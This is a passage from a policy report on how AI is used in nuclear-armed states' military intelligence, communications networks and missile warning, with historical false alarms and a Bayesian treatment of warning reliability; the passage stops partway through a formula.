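The papers and patents are the most detailed evidence. In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and other institutions described adapting Llama 13B, a model from the American company Meta, to analyse open sources on military subjects. Military patent applications cover methods for processing satellite images, picking out events from text and drafting intelligence reports. In December 2024, a state-owned defence institute filed a more ambitious application for training a military model on reports from human sources, intercepted signals, imagery, technical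 intelligence and open sources, so that it could help at every stage of intelligence work. Applicants can file for a patent without a working product, so this is evidence of little more than ambition.

Evidence of actual use is weaker. Recorded Future judges that the military has "likely" bought generative AI for open-source and scientific intelligence, and is "likely" using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for intelligence. The second judgement depends on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied such a model, and Recorded Future warns that sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

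Chinese military researchers are fairly frank about the drawbacks of large language models. The team that adapted Llama wrote that current models hallucinate too much to be used directly on open-source intelligence. Other researchers warned in February 2024 that the models' limits could have catastrophic consequences in command and control systems. A 2023 article described a shortage of training text, partly because state secrets are hard to use for training, which is also a problem for the Pentagon.

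Recorded Future also warns that a model trained to conform to Communist Party ideology, or on reports that already lean one way, could make intelligence less objective. Chinese authors might find this problem harder to raise. If most of the reports in the model's training data treat American exercises as preparations for war, its summary of the next exercise in a crisis may do the same, and the leader's estimate of *p*, the chance of an imminent attack, would rise for no good reason.

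### What Chinese experts hope and fear

Chinese scholars have found reasons for both optimism and alarm, sometimes in the same paper. On the hopeful side, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argue in a 2018 report, summarised by Saalman, that better reconnaissance can give more credible information to leaders of nuclear-armed states, which often distrust each other and have to guess at each other's intentions. They also suggest that AI could help inspectors verify disarmament. Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that more reliable early warning would reduce misjudgement.

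Chen and Zhu are most concerned about mobile missiles. They write that American work on tracking mobile launchers has made China and Russia worry about their ability to retaliate. In their view, AI can cause trouble by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remains possible. In Ellsberg's terms, Beijing's first-strike threshold could fall even if the tracking software did not work very well, as long as Beijing believed it did.

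They also list countermeasures: attacking the enemy's sensors, fooling its algorithms and deceiving its analysts. But they concede that these could lead to accidental escalation and further misjudgement. If China blinds an American satellite to protect its launchers, Washington also loses images that could have shown the launchers were still in their garrison.

These are academic opinions, and Saalman notes that Western writing has shaped much of this literature. They suggest that the case for AI as a threat to nuclear retaliation is well known in Beijing, but they do not show what the Central Military Commission, which controls China's nuclear weapons, believes.

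### India

Indian officials discuss military AI openly but rarely connect it with nuclear weapons. In 2018 a Ministry of Defence task force mentioned nuclear warfare as one area for AI but gave no specifics. A July 2022 report from the Department of Defence Production covers intelligence, surveillance, monitoring systems, autonomous weapons and the analysis of human behaviour, but Saalman points out that the word "nuclear" never appears in it.

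Official releases show that India is focusing on borders. It wants AI-enabled uncrewed systems to deal with incursions, terrorism, smuggling and natural disasters, as well as for conventional warfare. Saalman also lists work on recognising faces and voices, evaluating patterns of threats and building LLMs. These tools could still matter in a nuclear crisis because the borders are with China and Pakistan. A system that flags unusual troop movements near Kashmir would affect Indian leaders' view of Pakistan's intentions even if it was not designed for nuclear warning.

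The closest official link between AI and Indian nuclear weapons is in missile production. In February 2025, the director of a government missile laboratory said the laboratory uses AI to streamline production, including that of the Agni and Prithvi missiles.

Saalman also infers that India's Rafale jets, which can carry nuclear weapons, have a French AI accelerator that processes images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. This inference is doubtful because one of the trade articles behind it reported the upgrade in November 2024, two years after India received the last of its original Rafales.

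India's official silence on nuclear uses may mean that it has none, or that it prefers not to discuss those it has. Most of the public debate comes from retired officers and academics, who mainly call for human oversight and warn about escalation.

### Russia

Russia's interest is well documented, but much of the research is old. McDonnell and colleagues, whose research dates from 2021 and early 2022, describe Russian military work on AI for early warning, ISR, command systems and missile defence. Part of the motive was the same fear that Chen and Zhu describe, that better American surveillance would expose Russia's mobile missiles. Russian military authors insist that humans must stay in the loop for nuclear operations. Perimetr, a system for retaliating after a nuclear attack, is an uncertain case. It reportedly allows some automated operation, but this need not involve machine learning,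 and how the system works today is not public.

Russia may be limited more by its sensors than by its software. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* describes Russia's imagery, signals intelligence and missile warning satellites as advanced, but its space technology as in decline. Russia launched 17 times in 2025, compared with an average of at least 26 launches a year between 1995 and 2015.

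Some Russian companies now fill the gaps with Chinese satellites under other names. Hendrickx (2026), in *Flying under the radar*, identifies the "Okulus" satellites of the start-up Novyy Kosmos as Chinese radar satellites. After he published the first part of his findings, the company deleted the technical details from its user guide. A second start-up, L5, sells images from "Elsat-1", which is the Chinese satellite Chaohu-1, and can deliver them within three to four hours. In his example, Russia's emergencies ministry used the images in its work on floods and pollution. Still, anyone who counts only Russian satellites would underestimate what Russia can see.

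### France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

France's Rafale, the type of aircraft that carries its air-launched nuclear missile, can use the image accelerator that Saalman describes, made by the French company Thales. The nuclear-armed jets themselves may not have it. France has also reportedly upgraded its older Mirage jets with AI for targeting and reconnaissance. The claims about both aircraft come from industry and trade reporting, and neither shows that AI has a role in French nuclear warning or decisions.

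British military doctrine discusses the backlog of unread surveillance data at length, but there is no solid public evidence of AI being used in the intelligence or warning that supports Britain's nuclear submarines. Pakistan has disclosed no solid evidence of such use either.

Journalists have reported extensively on Israeli software that suggests targets in Gaza, so there is little doubt that Israel uses AI in conventional intelligence. But Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and any connection between them and its use of AI is guesswork.

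There is very little evidence about North Korea. According to *China poses a serious threat to American space dominance* (2026), the US Defense Intelligence Agency named it in October 2026 among the states using space capabilities in threatening ways, but this accusation concerns satellites and related weapons and is not evidence of AI use.

### Private companies in the 2026 Iran war

The clearest recent demonstration of AI-assisted surveillance outside the United States came from private Chinese companies. Before and during the American and Israeli war with Iran, they published the locations of US ships, aircraft and missile defences on social media.

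The best known is MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou in 2021. It does not disclose its data sources, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* infers from state media, the images themselves and two users' accounts that the company combines Chinese and Western satellite pictures with ship and aircraft transponder signals. Software labels the aircraft in the satellite images, and the transponder signals show movement between images. Warships and combat aircraft can switch off their transponders, but a tanker that keeps its transponder on may give away the ships or planes it is going to refuel.

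NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* reported that a MizarVision image of al-Udeid air base in Qatar from 26 February, two days before the war, showed one refuelling aircraft, two transport planes and about seven attack helicopters. By 1 March, MizarVision had also covered bases in Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and had tracked the carriers *Gerald R. Ford* and *Abraham Lincoln* on their way to the region.

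A second Hangzhou firm, Jing'an Technology, said it had combined ship and flight data to track more than 100 US warships and log more than 100,000 movements. It also released, and later deleted, what it called a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers. The B-2 can carry nuclear weapons, so if the recording was genuine, a private company had exposed part of America's nuclear force during a war.

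US officials and former intelligence analysts doubt that it was. Some of the other claims are also doubtful. MizarVision boasted that it had tracked the US build-up "months in advance" of the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, but analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the operation caught Beijing off guard. Either the company exaggerated, or the Chinese government made little use of the company's findings. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspects that Chinese intelligence is under pressure and welcomes firms that advertise how much China can see.

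Publishing a picture is also different from helping someone aim a missile. The U.S. Department of State's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026), a sanctions notice from May, accuses MizarVision of publishing images of US military activity. It makes more serious accusations against two other Chinese firms, saying that The Earth Eye provided imagery to Iran and that Chang Guang collected images in response to Iranian requests. However, Khomenko reports in *China's AI Satellites Are Helping Iran Hunt US Bases, Intelligence Warns* that Defense Intelligence Agency officials believe Iran's Revolutionary Guards used a Chinese company's AI-processed imagery to improve their targeting. These are official accusations from one side in the war, and little of the underlying evidence is public.

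### What governments can still hide

Less than two weeks into the war, the American companies Vantor and Planet agreed to Washington's request to delay or withhold images of the region. But Iranian state-affiliated media kept publishing high-resolution pictures of damaged US bases, and the Washington Post verified 109 of them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). BBC Verify used images from several international providers to find damage at 20 or more US sites in eight countries, according to IBTimes UK's *US Bases Across Eight Countries Hit, Hundreds of Millions in Damage*. Sanctions also had limited effect, and one Chinese firm used them in a recruitment advertisement, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*.

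A government can thus restrain its own companies, especially when it is their largest customer, but not a rival's. This limit could help in a nuclear crisis, because a commercial image of launchers still in their garrison could calm even a government with few satellites of its own. A surprise attack is also harder to prepare when anyone who can buy satellite images may be watching.

But a third party can do damage by carelessly labeling an accurate image. Suppose the United States spreads its bombers over more airfields so that one strike cannot destroy them all. A company posts images of the move with the caption "bombers deploy for attack", and the post reaches the other side's leaders before their analysts have checked it. The company's relationship with its government adds to the confusion. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute notes that Beijing can benefit from such firms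 while disclaiming responsibility for them, so Washington may not know whether a post is advertising, military help to an enemy or a deliberate signal.

Asked about adversaries sharing intelligence with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "ultimately we move things around". That is sensible in a conventional war, but moving nuclear forces is one of the signs that the other side watches for.

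### Why secrecy matters for stability

Each state has to guess how well its opponent's AI can find its weapons, and the safe guess is usually the pessimistic one. For example, a country with 100 mobile missile launchers might want at least 20 to survive an attack, while its staff think the enemy could find and destroy between 50 and 90 per cent of them. Fifty launchers would survive at the low estimate, which is more than enough, but only 10 would survive at the high one. A cautious government would therefore build another 100, so that 20 would survive even if 90 per cent were destroyed. If the true figure is 50 per cent, 100 would now survive, five times what the country wanted. The enemy sees only that the force has doubled, and may respond by improving its own forces and surveillance.

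New launchers take years to build, but in a crisis the same pessimism would lead to quicker measures, such as dispersing existing launchers early or preparing to fire on warning, which can frighten the other side within hours. McDonnell and colleagues count the difficulty of judging AI's effect on the military balance as a nuclear risk in itself, because leaders' choices in a crisis depend on that balance. Boasts by companies like Jing'an, which told its followers that "in the eyes of AI, there is no absolute 'stealth'", make that effect even harder to judge.

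Secrecy also has some stabilising effects. An attacker cannot be sure how well its software will work against an enemy who is trying hard to hide its missiles, and a first strike that might miss a dozen of them is very risky. Full disclosure would also show an opponent how to fool the system. A government could instead disclose what it uses AI for but not how well it works. Saalman thinks talks between China, India and the United States could start there, because technical and industry reports on specific functions are more comparable across the three countries than official policies are. However, an opponent could not easily check such a statement, because satellites can be used to count missile silos but not to identify the software a warning centre is running.

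## How are AI and new networks changing military communications?

Armed forces are adding AI and many more links to their communications networks so that messages get through more reliably. Intelligence such as a satellite image of a missile launcher is useful only if it reaches a commander, and nuclear deterrence depends on orders being able to reach the weapons. Most of these upgrades are for conventional forces. Public evidence suggests that AI in nuclear communications is used for network defence and maintenance, and there is no sign that it handles launch orders.

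### How messages get lost

A jammer drowns out a signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. It is usually closer to the receiver than the transmitter is, which gives it an advantage because radio power falls with the square of the distance. If a satellite 36,000 kilometres up and a jammer 100 kilometres away transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal arrives about 130,000 times stronger. A large dish pointed at the satellite can make up much of the difference, but the small antenna on a vehicle cannot.

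Messages also fail because of damage, congestion and intrusion. Bombs can destroy ground stations, and nuclear explosions disturb the atmosphere so that radio signals fluctuate or disappear for a time. If a thousand users send video at once, a short urgent message may wait in the queue. An intruder in the network might delete a message, delay it or try to forge one.

Crews must be able to verify a nuclear order as well as receive it. In a typical scheme, the sender's equipment combines the message with a secret key to produce a short code, which is sent with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if anyone has altered a single character, the codes do not match. The American procedures are secret, but *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes missile crews using dual keys and cross-checks to verify each emergency action message.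 Authentication lets crews detect a forged order, but it does not ensure that a real one reaches them.

Nuclear orders have the advantage of being short. A transmitter can send them slowly and repeat them many times, so a receiver can pick them out of heavy noise. The very low frequency signals that reach submerged submarines carry little data, but enough for an order.

### Radios that sense the spectrum

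The traditional defence against jamming is frequency hopping, in which two radios jump between channels in a secret sequence. If a jammer blocks 30 of 100 channels, the radios lose about 30 per cent of their hops, and error-correcting codes can repair only some of the loss.

A spectrum-sensing radio first measures the energy in each channel. Software then classifies each signal, for example as a friendly radar, a television station or a jammer, and picks the clear channels. The radio has to tell its partner about the change. The jammer may block that message too, so the two radios also need a fallback channel agreed in advance. Against the same jammer, they would lose almost nothing until the jammer moved to other channels. The radio can also change its *waveform*, the pattern in which the signal carries data. Transmitting each bit for ten times as long puts ten times the energy into it but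 cuts the data rate to a tenth.

If a radio uses some channels more than others, a good jammer can listen, learn which ones they are and block them. Hopping between channels in a secret random sequence prevents this because there is no such pattern of use to learn. It therefore makes sense to combine the two methods, hopping at random among the channels that currently look clear.

Militaries have used frequency hopping for decades, along with shortwave radios that test several frequencies and choose the best. Radios that learn which channels and waveforms to use are mostly still in trials. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, a contest that ended in 2019 and required teams' AI radios to share a crowded band. There is no public evidence that any link carrying nuclear orders uses a learning radio.

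### Software that reroutes traffic

Each router in a network keeps a map of the links and a value for each one, such as its delay. It also sends regular test messages to its neighbours. When a neighbour stops responding, the router sends an update to the others, and all of them recalculate the path with the lowest total around the gap. The internet has worked this way for decades, and military networks use the same methods.

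Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, classify such pathfinding programs as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Learning software might also detect that delays on a link are rising as they did before earlier failures, and move traffic before the link breaks. Hays thinks AI could contribute to NC3 by detecting disruptions and rerouting around them faster than human operators. DARPA is still developing autonomous programs to defend important networks.

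Routing software does not need to read the messages it forwards. If the sender has encrypted and authenticated an order, a routing error can delay or lose it but cannot turn it into a different order. Hays warns that automatic rerouting might bypass people who are supposed to take part in a decision, a subtler danger that he rates as a medium risk. Suppose the link to a flying command post slows down, so the software sends attack assessments through another headquarters. The officers there would then have the best information and the general on the aircraft would have little, so authority would shift in practice without anyone deciding that it should.

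Automatic rerouting responds in the seconds after a link fails, but people can also move network services deliberately to prepare for trouble over days or weeks. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters* that the U.S. Army's network command transferred digital services between regions for the first time before the 2026 war with Iran, to support its Middle East hub. The transfer was meant to let staff in the crisis region concentrate on the crisis while others ran the network.

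### Many small satellites

The United States has long relied on a few large communications satellites in high orbit. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called similar missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The alternative is to put many small satellites in low orbit. Destroying one satellite in a network of six removes a sixth of the network, while destroying one of 126 removes less than one per cent. Low satellites are also harder to jam because, at equal power, a signal from 1,000 kilometres away arrives about 1,300 times as strong as one from 36,000 kilometres.

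A satellite at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres can reach only users within roughly 3,000 kilometres of the point beneath it, so it must relay messages through other satellites to get them across an ocean. The Space Development Agency (SDA), the Pentagon body building the network, wants to do this with lasers, which could improve on traditional radio, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Laser Communications* (2025). A laser beam may be only about 100 metres wide after travelling thousands of kilometres, which makes it very hard for an enemy to intercept or jam. But the two satellites must keep this narrow beam on each other while moving at more than 7 kilometres a second.

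SDA launched its demonstration batch of 27 satellites in 2023 and 2024, and the first operational batch will have about 154, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation*. In an early test in November 2023, satellites sent signals to a ground site over Link 16, the radio network that US and allied aircraft and ships use to share tracks (Albon, 2023, *Space Development Agency demonstrates Link 16 satellite connectivity*). Link 16 normally reaches only as far as the horizon, so a satellite relay could greatly extend its range.

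Progress since then has been uneven. SDA launched its first 21 operational satellites in September 2025 and expected that they could start serving users within four to six months (Albon, *Space Development Agency launches first operational satellites*, 2025). In March 2026, with 42 in orbit, SDA had paused launches to fix problems and was at least three months late in demonstrating the laser links (Breaking Defense, *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use*, 2026). A July launch raised the number of relay satellites to 63, half the planned total, but the laser mesh was still "dark and unproven", according to Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026).

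In August, Jewett (2026) reported in *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* that checks on the July satellites had gone much faster. SpaceX launched another 21 satellites on 10 October, according to Wall (2026) in *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*. At least two-thirds of the planned relay satellites have therefore been launched, but they are of limited use until they can pass messages to neighbouring satellites.

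The Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s *Space Development Agency Should Be More Realistic and Transparent* (2026) warned that SDA might not deliver its satellites' missile-tracking capability as planned. GAO found many of the same problems across the wider network, including the relay satellites (Breaking Defense's *SDA must be more realistic about real risks*, 2026). Each batch needs replacing about five years after launch, so maintaining 126 relay satellites requires about 25 new ones a year.

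Having many satellites protects a network against an enemy who has to destroy them one at a time. It helps much less against a nuclear explosion in low orbit, whose radiation could damage many satellites at once. Hays notes that Russia may be preparing to place a nuclear weapon there. A fault in the satellites' shared software could also disable many of them at once.

### Detecting intruders and failing equipment

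Anomaly detection software learns what normal traffic looks like and scores new events by how unusual they are. Suppose a terminal normally sends 40 short messages a day to the same two addresses. If it contacts a third address at three in the morning, the software alerts an analyst. The same method can spot failing equipment, such as a transmitter that runs hotter than usual for its power output.

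Software that detects intrusions by looking for unusual traffic seems well suited to nuclear networks because their routine traffic is so regular. But in a crisis, backup stations would come online and message volumes would jump, and software trained on peacetime traffic might flag much of this as an intrusion. If the software can also disconnect suspicious terminals by itself, it could cut off a command post just when that post is most needed. A cautious design would let the software alert people automatically but require a person to approve any disconnection on a nuclear link.

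AI for cyber defense is the furthest along in military networks. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told Congress that U.S. Cyber Command, which he heads, is investing in AI to detect threats and respond to them faster. He described a growing series of pilot projects, many of them "having operational impacts today", and a five-year plan for wider use. He was speaking of military networks in general. Scharre and Depp mention cybersecurity as an area where work on AI continues in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but they do not claim that a finished system is in service.

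Mishra and Reiner list predictive maintenance among the current uses of AI in NC3, but the software they cite as an example comes from Army laboratory research, not a working nuclear link. In August 2026 the Air Force was looking for a single AI interface to the maintenance data for its Minuteman III missiles, which is spread across 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. Hays rates monitoring and maintenance as low-risk uses, which seems right as long as a missed fault does not make people falsely confident in a link.

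### Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control

The US armed services bought many of their radios and computers separately, so an Army missile battery may be unable to use a track from a Navy aircraft until someone retypes it. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to fix this. "Combined" refers to allies, "joint" to the different services, and "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

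Before a track can move from the aircraft to the battery, software must convert it, including its position, time and margin of error, into a format both systems can use. The network then has to find a path to the battery and check that the battery's crew is allowed to see the data. AI is used when several sensors report the same target, or when several units could attack it and a commander wants a recommendation.

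CJADC2 is a collection of programmes at different stages. The Air Force's contribution, the Advanced Battle Management System, includes cloud computing and networks that can route around damage. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that AI systems produced thousands of solutions to battle management problems in the service's recent experiments. These are still trials. So many solutions are helpful only if the software can rank them well, because no staff could check them all during a battle.

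CJADC2 is mainly for conventional war, but it also affects NC3. Hays considers its tools for detecting threats and sharing data directly relevant to nuclear forces, and he wants NC3 modernisation to fit with CJADC2 without losing priority. The Congressional Research Service reports that defence officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional communications and have looked to commercial systems for future improvements. SDA's design also connects its relay satellites to missile-tracking satellites, so an enemy who attacked the relays to slow American conventional strikes might also delay missile warnings.

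### Modernising nuclear communications

Much of the NC3 modernisation budget pays for aircraft and satellites. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $1.3 billion for the Evolved Strategic Satellite Communications programme, which will replace the hardened Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites. It requested another $1.2 billion to modernise the airborne relay to submarines, including a new aircraft, the E-130J. The E-130J will replace the E-6B as a relay but not as a flying launch control centre, a role whose future was still under study in 2025.

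The new satellites will have an open design that can accommodate AI later, for example to manage links as conditions change. Hays sees a risk in moving from old analogue equipment to digital systems, because the old equipment is immune to some modern cyber attacks and connecting it to new digital components gives intruders ways in. US law requires an annual assessment of how well NC3 would withstand a cyber attack.

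Officials have become more open about AI. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, did not mention it directly. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI integration alongside NC3 modernisation in a speech in August 2026. But as of January 2026, Hays found no explicit US policy decision to put AI into NC3's critical decision points. Congress has stated that AI should not compromise the "validation of communication from command authorities", which includes authenticating orders.

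One good technical reason to go slowly is the lack of realistic test data. No modern communications network has operated in a nuclear war, so developers must rely on exercises and simulations, which may leave out the conditions that matter most.

Certifying software is hard even with a good simulator. To show with 95 per cent confidence that software fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure. If developers then retrain the software on new data, the old results may no longer apply.

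Some software is also hard to inspect. Mishra and Reiner write that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems that are transparent, predictable and verifiable. A deterministic system can lack these qualities. For example, a neural network with fixed settings can give the same output every time for the same input, but engineers cannot easily tell from its millions of settings how it will handle an untested input. Hays adds that commercial secrecy and excessive classification can keep outside experts from checking such systems.

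### Hotlines and CATALINK

Governments also need to reach their adversaries. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Moscow and Washington took many hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct link the next year. It carried text rather than speech so that leaders had time to think and translators had exact wording to work from.

The link has been useful at least occasionally. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship and were not joining the war. Indian and Pakistani generals arranged their ceasefire of May 2025 over their own hotline. In such cases the technology is simple, and it is valuable because it lets one side explain a movement before the other guesses at the reason.

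The most common weakness of hotlines is that nobody has to answer them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Hays notes that many of the arrangements Washington and Moscow made to reduce nuclear risk had decayed by the 2000s. Hotlines also tend to end in capital cities and military headquarters, which might not survive the early stages of a nuclear war. A leader who suspects a trick may disbelieve a message even if it arrives intact.

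Machine translation could give a leader a draft translation within seconds, but even small errors are dangerous. Translating "we may be forced to respond" as "we will be forced to respond" would turn a warning into a threat. On the Moscow–Washington link, each side writes in its own language and the receiving side translates, so the recipient always has the original. The sensible use of AI would be to produce a quick draft and mark ambiguous phrases, while human translators settle the final wording. There is no solid public evidence that any nuclear hotline relies on machine translation.

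CATALINK is a proposal for a hotline that could survive more damage and include more countries. The Institute for Security and Technology, which sponsors it, describes it in *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) as "a resilient global communications system" for preventing conflict or its escalation. The concept combines a simple, secure handheld device for leaders with a network that can pass short messages over several kinds of radio link. If one link is down, a relay can hold the message and forward it when another opens.

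CATALINK's design would be open to inspection, because no government would trust a rival's device that it could not examine. The software should also be simple for this reason. No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have adopted CATALINK, and having the device would not make an unwilling leader use it.

### Do better links make a crisis safer?

The first-strike model implies that communication links that can survive an attack are stabilising, because a government with them loses less by waiting. It also has less reason to let local commanders fire without further orders. Hays therefore puts resilience and redundancy ahead of speed.

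The case against these networks is that their complex software can become a weak point shared by every link. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has three independent paths to its submarines, each with a 50 per cent chance of surviving an attack. The chance that at least one survives is 87.5 per cent. The country then adds three more such paths and new software to manage all six. Whether this improves its chance of reaching the submarines depends on whether the software keeps working and whether the original three paths can still work without it.

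| Chance that the new software fails | Order can get through if all six paths need the software | Order can get through if the old paths work without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 5% | 93.5% | 97.9% |
| 15% | 83.7% | 96.8% |

If all six paths need the software and it fails 15 per cent of the time, doubling the number of paths makes the country's communications worse. The upgrade breaks even at a software failure rate of about 11 per cent. If the old paths still work without the software, the upgrade helps in every row.

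Leaders also act on what they believe about their communication links, and because testing is limited, they may not know which row of the table applies to them. A president who distrusts the new software may feel pressure to act early even if it works well. A simple backup that crews practise using with the AI switched off should therefore improve both the network and the leader's confidence in it.

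Better communications also worry a rival, because they help an attacker as well as a defender. A state planning a first strike needs to coordinate its forces and keep control if the enemy retaliates. *When machine learning comes to nuclear communication systems* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that NC3 systems helped the Cold War powers signal what they could and would do, and that machine learning makes such signals more uncertain. A rival cannot inspect the software, so it may not know whether an upgrade is for defence or attack.

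Timing probably matters more than the technology. Satellites launched over several years on a public schedule give a rival little reason to expect an imminent attack. A sudden change to command networks during a crisis is much more alarming, and reasonably so, since the U.S. Army's transfer of network services did come before a war. But a government that moved its services only as a precaution would look much the same from outside. It could explain the move over a hotline, but this would help only if the other side answered and believed the explanation.

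## Does AI make missile warning more or less reliable?

AI could make missile warning more reliable by filtering out false detections. But it could also make warning less reliable if one program processes both satellite and radar data, because a single mistake can then look like two separate confirmations. No state is publicly known to rely on machine learning for nuclear attack warning, so the best guide is the record of older computers, which contributed to serious false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

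### From launch to conference

A rocket's exhaust consists mainly of hot water vapour and carbon dioxide, which glow strongly at certain infrared wavelengths. The same gases in the cool atmosphere absorb most of the sunlight at those wavelengths, so the plume stands out against a dark Earth. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) says that Soviet satellites probably watched at 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres for this reason. However, the atmosphere also hides the plume at first. From the low angle at which Soviet satellites viewed the American missile fields, a sensor working at 2.7 micrometres would detect a missile only after it had climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, and one working at 4.3 micrometres only after 30 to 40 kilometres. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning to get fewer false alarms.

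The American system compared each infrared signal with signals from earlier Soviet launches, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater. It had to be sensitive enough to catch every missile, so it also reacted to natural events that looked similar. Ground radars provided the independent check.

When the data were ambiguous, duty officers at four command posts held a *missile display conference*. If the commander of NORAD thought the threat might be real, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions such as preparing aircraft for take-off. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the President. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 more about detections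 that might have threatened North America. Four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, and none to an attack conference. Hays describes a similar series of conferences in use today.

Warning time depends mostly on where the missile is launched. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, reports that infrared satellites can give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile, which has a half-hour flight, compared with about 15 minutes from the first large radars. For missiles launched from submarines off the American coast, radars of the late 1960s gave only three to seven minutes. Russia's position in 2000 was worse. Forden and colleagues calculated that American submarine missiles launched from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than 10 minutes after Russian radar first detected them, and that missiles from the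 Pacific could do so with no warning.

Leaders get only part of this time. Suppose radar confirms an intercontinental attack 15 minutes after launch, and missile crews need the last five minutes before impact to receive an order and fire. That leaves ten minutes for assessment, the conference and the decision. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir by his former aide Robert Gates.

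### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens in Colorado showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive, the data came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers, and it somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many later accounts repeat this error.

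The display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, according to the White House and Pentagon memos in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received some sensor data directly, so officers there noticed the mismatch within a minute. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that a threat assessment conference had judged the alarm false in under six minutes.

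Other documents from the National Security Archive are hard to reconcile with Brown's account. According to the archive's summary, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. The discrepancy matters for judging how close the call was, but in both accounts sensor data revealed the error. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the President's airborne command post had taken off, though the President was not aboard.

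A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to other headquarters caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD staff told the command they had no sign of a launch, but they could not see the false messages because they had no display of what their equipment was sending.

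Officers recognised the error within minutes. The direct sensor feeds showed nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce, and different headquarters saw different numbers. The fault recurred three days later when NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, since people had caught the mistake. But in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right, because starting a bomber's engines is far short of dropping a bomb but could still alarm an opponent who sees it.

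On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service that year reported one American missile launch, then four more. High clouds over a missile base in Montana had probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor, according to Forden and colleagues. The satellite's low viewing angle normally reduced reflected sunlight, but near the equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the centre that checked satellite warnings, reported a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and because he had no confirmation from radar.

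Petrov's decision was sensible, but it was probably not the only safeguard against a Soviet launch. In Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, explains that such alerts also went automatically to higher headquarters. Soviet procedure then required several confirmations before a launch, the last of which was evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

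### How much an alarm proves

Even a very accurate sensor gives mostly false alarms when its target is rare enough, as with missile launchers among ordinary vehicles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack is under way in one hour in a million. A satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one hour in 100,000, or about once every 11 years. Over 100 million hours there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of alarms (99 in 1,099) would be real attacks.

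The general formula is

*p* = (*q* × *d*) / (*q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *f*),

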